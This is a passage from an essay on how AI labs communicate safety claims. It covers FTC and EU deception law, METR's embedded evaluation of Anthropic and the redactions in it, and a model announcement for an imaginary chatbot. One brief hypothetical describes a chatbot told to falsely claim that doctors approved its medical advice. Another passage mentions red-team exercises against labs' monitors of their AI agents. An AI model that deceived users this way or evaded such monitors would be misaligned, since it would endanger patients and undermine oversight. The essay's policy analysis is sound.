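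As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether any of OpenAI's safety claims was deceptive, and perhaps none ever will. Meta settled a similar wave of state lawsuits in August for $18 billion. If OpenAI settled too, the line between a safety boast and a deceptive claim would remain about as unclear as it is now.

### The FTC's inquiry

The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

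*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the testing organisation with which Anthropic planned to review its own incidents. Labs cite outside testers as a reason to believe their safety claims, so a regulator checking those claims would want to know what the testers could see.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over evidence before any lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also covers the demands, but the details here come from one unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Each demand is reportedly more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for marketing materials. The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations and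 to make executives testify.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the labs told the public with what they knew. But it hasn't accused either lab of deception, and investigations often end without a case. No further step appears to have become public by early December. Even if the FTC proves deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It can obtain an order against repeating the conduct and then seek fines if the company disobeys.

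### Trust marks and manipulative AI in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. One is displaying "a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent" without the necessary authorisation. A start-up that puts a certifier's logo on its chatbot's home page without permission breaks this rule however good the chatbot is, and a regulator doesn't have to show that the logo influenced anyone.

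The rule requires a company to have authorisation to display a seal, but a company can meet that requirement by buying one from a certifier that never refuses anybody. The rule may also not cover a badge that a company invents for itself, because there is nobody to authorise it. The EU has closed this gap for sustainability labels, which since 27 September 2026 must be based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority. These include labels about a product's social characteristics, so an "ethical AI" badge might arguably be covered, though a badge promising accurate answers almost certainly isn't.

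Practices not on the blacklist fall under a general test much like the American one. A company misleads consumers if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made, even if every fact in it is correct. The directive covers only sales to consumers, so it wouldn't help an employer who bought hiring software because of a misleading seal.

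Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that secretly steers users into ruinous investments could violate the ban, but a press release exaggerating the chatbot's safety could not, because the AI system itself has to use the technique. The ban could also apply to a safety claim made by the chatbot, for example if a company instructed it to tell patients falsely that doctors had approved its advice and some of them came to serious harm. The Act also provides for fines when companies give authorities misleading information in reply to a request, but that rule doesn't cover what they tell the public.

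### Unwarranted trust without a false claim

Deception law can apply to a true statement that conveys something false. It is much harder to apply to a polished screen, a fluent answer or a commercial made of questions, which can raise trust without conveying anything definite enough to prove false.

A seal with lax standards is even harder to challenge legally, because every statement about it may be accurate. If TRUSTe had never promised annual checks, its seal could have misled just as many shoppers, but the FTC would have had a weaker case.

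The legal tolerance for puffery also depends on the assumption that people don't rely on vague praise. The small experiment with the diet app, in which empty explanations worked almost as well as real ones, casts some doubt on this. It didn't test advertising slogans, but it suggests that a phrase with no factual content can still raise trust. If a slogan such as "built for safety" has the same effect, companies are paying for an influence on customers that the law assumes such slogans don't have.

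The FTC's power over unfair practices could fill part of the gap, since it requires no false statement. But it requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and misplaced trust isn't an injury until someone acts on it and is harmed. A much broader ban, on raising trust by any means that would work equally well for a bad product, would create other problems because a careful company could violate it just by making its product look good.

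## How can an AI lab communicate so that trust follows the facts?

A lab can obey every law against deception and still win trust that its model doesn't deserve. To avoid this, it has to make claims that it would have had to change if the model had been worse, and let outsiders check them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, calls a claim verifiable if it is definite enough to be false and people outside the lab can find evidence for or against it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. The paper proposes ten ways to make claims easier to check, including outside audits, rewards for people who find safety faults, and precise measurement of the computing power that labs use in training.

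Labs have taken up some of these ideas. METR's *Updates*, a list of the evaluator's publications, names eight companies that had published safety frameworks by February 2025. It also describes two exercises in 2026, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that labs use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If testers like these ever find nothing, that will be informative, because they have shown that they look hard and publish bad news.

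### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on this basis. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive information that Anthropic judges to fall within categories set beforehand.

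Anthropic reasons that publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so an evaluator should see it and publish conclusions instead. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, METR, as well as Anthropic, which helps only if METR is more willing than Anthropic to report bad news.

METR's funding is one reason to think it is independent. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading labs. It does accept "significant free tokens", or free use of the companies' models, which a lab could withdraw, along with its cooperation, after a harsh report. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. Few evaluators could copy METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so the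 others will need another source of funding. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that included payment from a central fund and random assignment. Donations mean METR doesn't depend on the labs for pay, but Anthropic still chose METR as its evaluator.

METR's record is stronger evidence of its independence than its funding is. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. An evaluator that feared losing access could have sent that criticism privately. METR later published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and it kept the original online.

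In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The May review is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced METR, though nobody knows how much harsher a reviewer without them would have been. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners represent a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR can only tell the public what it found, which can still make trust in Anthropic better informed but gives METR much less authority than the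 comparison suggests.

### What METR could not publish

On 5 November METR published a finding on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

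METR had also seen the private version of a report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the estimate but made it sound more certain than it was, and readers who had only the public version couldn't have known this.

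Readers can't check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any lab that redacts a report could include the same information so that readers can see how much is missing.

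Evidence can also be lost when companies withdraw from an assessment. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR assess the danger from AI agents that they used internally. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. But a company could withdraw unannounced, so the report might have covered only companies that were content with their results.

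METR did most of the work for its November assessment before the new arrangement began. Under the older terms, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The new categories sound narrower but may cover much of the same material, since Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it can't share. As of early December, no assessment made entirely under the new terms appears to have come out.

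The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs put competition before public safety.

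Byrne's second request is hard to refuse on the grounds White gave, because rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but could learn whether a second reader thought it supported METR's conclusion.

### What the White House accord adds

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic, companies pledged "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A lab could satisfy that wording by choosing a friendly evaluator, showing it one model and publishing nothing.

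The accord is a form of self-regulation, so its force depends largely on the companies that signed it. In principle, the FTC could treat a broken public pledge as deception, but it would have to show that the pledge gave consumers a definite and false impression. The phrase "partner with" is vague, which makes that harder to show. Gyges's objection, written about METR before the signing, also applies here. If a lab can end the partnership whenever it likes, it can do so when the evaluator is about to report something serious.

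The signatories could make the pledge easier to check by agreeing on what evaluators may see, who selects them and whether they may publish failures. They could also promise to announce when an evaluator leaves and to let the evaluator explain why. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. Public funding would let evaluators work without the labs' money, but it wouldn't guarantee them access.

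### What to include in a safety claim

Before a lab runs a test, it should publish what result would count as a failure and how it would respond. Readers can then see that the model could have failed, and the lab can't change the threshold afterwards without anyone noticing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that a lab should honour its thresholds even when it thinks a result "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find excuses. He accepts that good evidence can justify looser rules, but wants the bar for changing them to be much higher, especially when a release is waiting. A lab that changes a threshold can at least publish the old one, the result that crossed it and its reasons for the change.

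A lab should report the tests its model failed alongside the tests it passed, in the same document and with the same prominence. If the failures appear only in an appendix, most readers will form their opinion from the passes.

A lab that cites an outside evaluator should disclose who chose the evaluator, who paid it, and any non-cash support it received, such as METR's free tokens. Readers also need to know whether the lab could redact the report, refuse access to evidence or prevent publication. An evaluator with a conflict of interest may still be right, but readers need to know about the conflict to take it into account.

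Safety claims also go out of date. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic was right to correct the rating, but anyone who had read only the earlier report would not know it had changed. A lab should therefore date each claim, name the model version it covers, and post any correction on the page where the claim first appeared.

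Finally, a lab should test whether readers understand a report. Asking whether they like it, or whether it increased their trust, would favour the most reassuring version. The same problem arose with explanation interfaces, where people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice.

### A safety announcement before and after

Suppose an imaginary lab is releasing a chatbot called Juniper 3. Its first draft reads:

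> Juniper 3 is our safest model yet. Independent doctors rigorously tested its medical advice, and it was safe 97% of the time. We remain committed to transparency.

A better version would read:

> Juniper 3 failed one of our two tests of medical advice, and we changed it as a result. On 1,000 questions that included all the relevant facts, it gave 30 dangerous answers. Our limit was 50. On 1,000 questions that left out an important fact, such as another drug the patient was taking, it gave 220. Our limit was 100, and our previous model gave 310. Juniper 3 now asks about missing facts before it answers. On 1,000 new questions of this kind, it gave 61 dangerous answers. We published both limits in August 2026. Harbour Clinical ran the tests in November. We chose and paid the firm, and it can publish its findings without our approval. Nobody tested Juniper 3 on questions about children. If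 later tests change these results, we will correct this page.

| First draft | Better version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "our safest model yet" | Opens with the failed test | Many people read only the first sentence. |
| Makes no specific comparison | Gives the previous model's result on the same test | Readers can see how large the improvement is and what it covers. |
| "Safe 97% of the time" | Gives results for complete and incomplete questions | The 97% was true only of complete questions, and real patients often leave things out. |
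| Mentions no limit | Gives both limits and when the lab published them | Readers learn that the model could have failed. |
| Doesn't mention any repair | Describes the change and gives results on new questions | The lab might have fitted the repair to the old questions. |
| "Independent doctors rigorously tested" | Names the firm and discloses who chose and paid it | Readers can judge its independence and ask it for the full results. |
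| Leaves the scope open | Mentions that nobody tested questions about children | Parents might otherwise rely on a result that doesn't apply to them. |
| "Committed to transparency" | Leaves this out | A careless lab could write the same words. |

The lab could have chosen different limits, and a doctor may think 50 dangerous answers in 1,000 is far too many. The first draft gives the doctor nothing to object to, but with the better version the doctor can dispute the limit and the lab has to defend it.

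### How to test the announcement

An experiment could show whether the better version leads to better-calibrated trust. The researchers would need two models. Suppose 95% of the safer model's answers are safe to follow, compared with 80% of the other's. The lab's writers would prepare an announcement for each model in each style, under the same rules. They would write about the less safe model as if the lab were going to release it.

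The first useful result might come before anyone recruits readers. If the writers produce nearly the same text for both models, readers can't use it to tell the models apart, and any trust it adds is unwarranted.

Next, the researchers randomly give each participant one of the four announcements. They ask how many of the model's next 100 answers the participant would follow without a second opinion. They also ask what the announcement means, for example whether the tests covered children and what result would have been a failure. The results might look like this:

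| Answers people would follow, out of 100 (invented) | Safer model (95 safe) | Less safe model (80 safe) | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-draft style | 88 | 87 | 87.5 | 1 |
| Better style | 92 | 78 | 85 | 14 |

The better style lowers average trust, so a marketing team that looked only at the average would reject it. But the gap in trust between the models is now 14 points, close to the real difference of 15, and trust in each model is near the right level. Matching the gap alone isn't enough, because if people would follow 60 answers from the safer model and 45 from the other, the gap would be exactly right but they would reject a lot of good advice.

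The study would need only about 116 participants in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in gaps as large as the one in the table, assuming people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting smaller differences would take many more people.

Study participants probably read more carefully than the public does, and most people will hear about a model from a headline or a short post. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with a journalist's summary of each announcement. They should also let some participants use a simulation of the chatbot, because people may not act on advice the way they plan to. At the end, they should tell all participants that the models were invented.

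### Objections to candour

Honest reports could make people distrust a model that deserves their trust. Someone who reads that Juniper 3 gave 61 dangerous answers may not know that its predecessor did worse, or how often other sources of advice are wrong. Including these comparisons helps, and the experiment would show whether it helps enough. If people followed far fewer than 95 of the safer model's answers, the lab should rewrite the announcement before it concludes that candour doesn't work. But people who thought the chatbot was almost never wrong should trust it less after reading about its errors.

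Candour could also help attackers, but a lab can usually disclose that a safeguard failed without publishing the method. Giving evaluators access creates another risk, because attackers can target them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A lab can reasonably require strong security before granting access, but it shouldn't cite security to justify redactions that mainly protect it from competitors.

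A candid lab may also lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing, just as a product with a low privacy grade may lose out to one with no label. Even when both labs publish, the one that uses the harder test can look less safe. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. The candid lab may gain some credibility by admitting what a careless lab would not, but only if customers notice, and they may still prefer the product with no published failures.

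One lab can't remove this disadvantage alone. Several labs could agree to publish the same tests in the same format by the same date, or a law could require it, so that people wouldn't mistake a lab's silence for a good result. METR's pilot with four companies was a step in this direction. The public would learn more from a second round if the companies agreed beforehand that METR would announce any company's withdrawal. Until there is a common rule, a lab can publish its failure limits and correct its old claims, since neither would help a rival build a better model.
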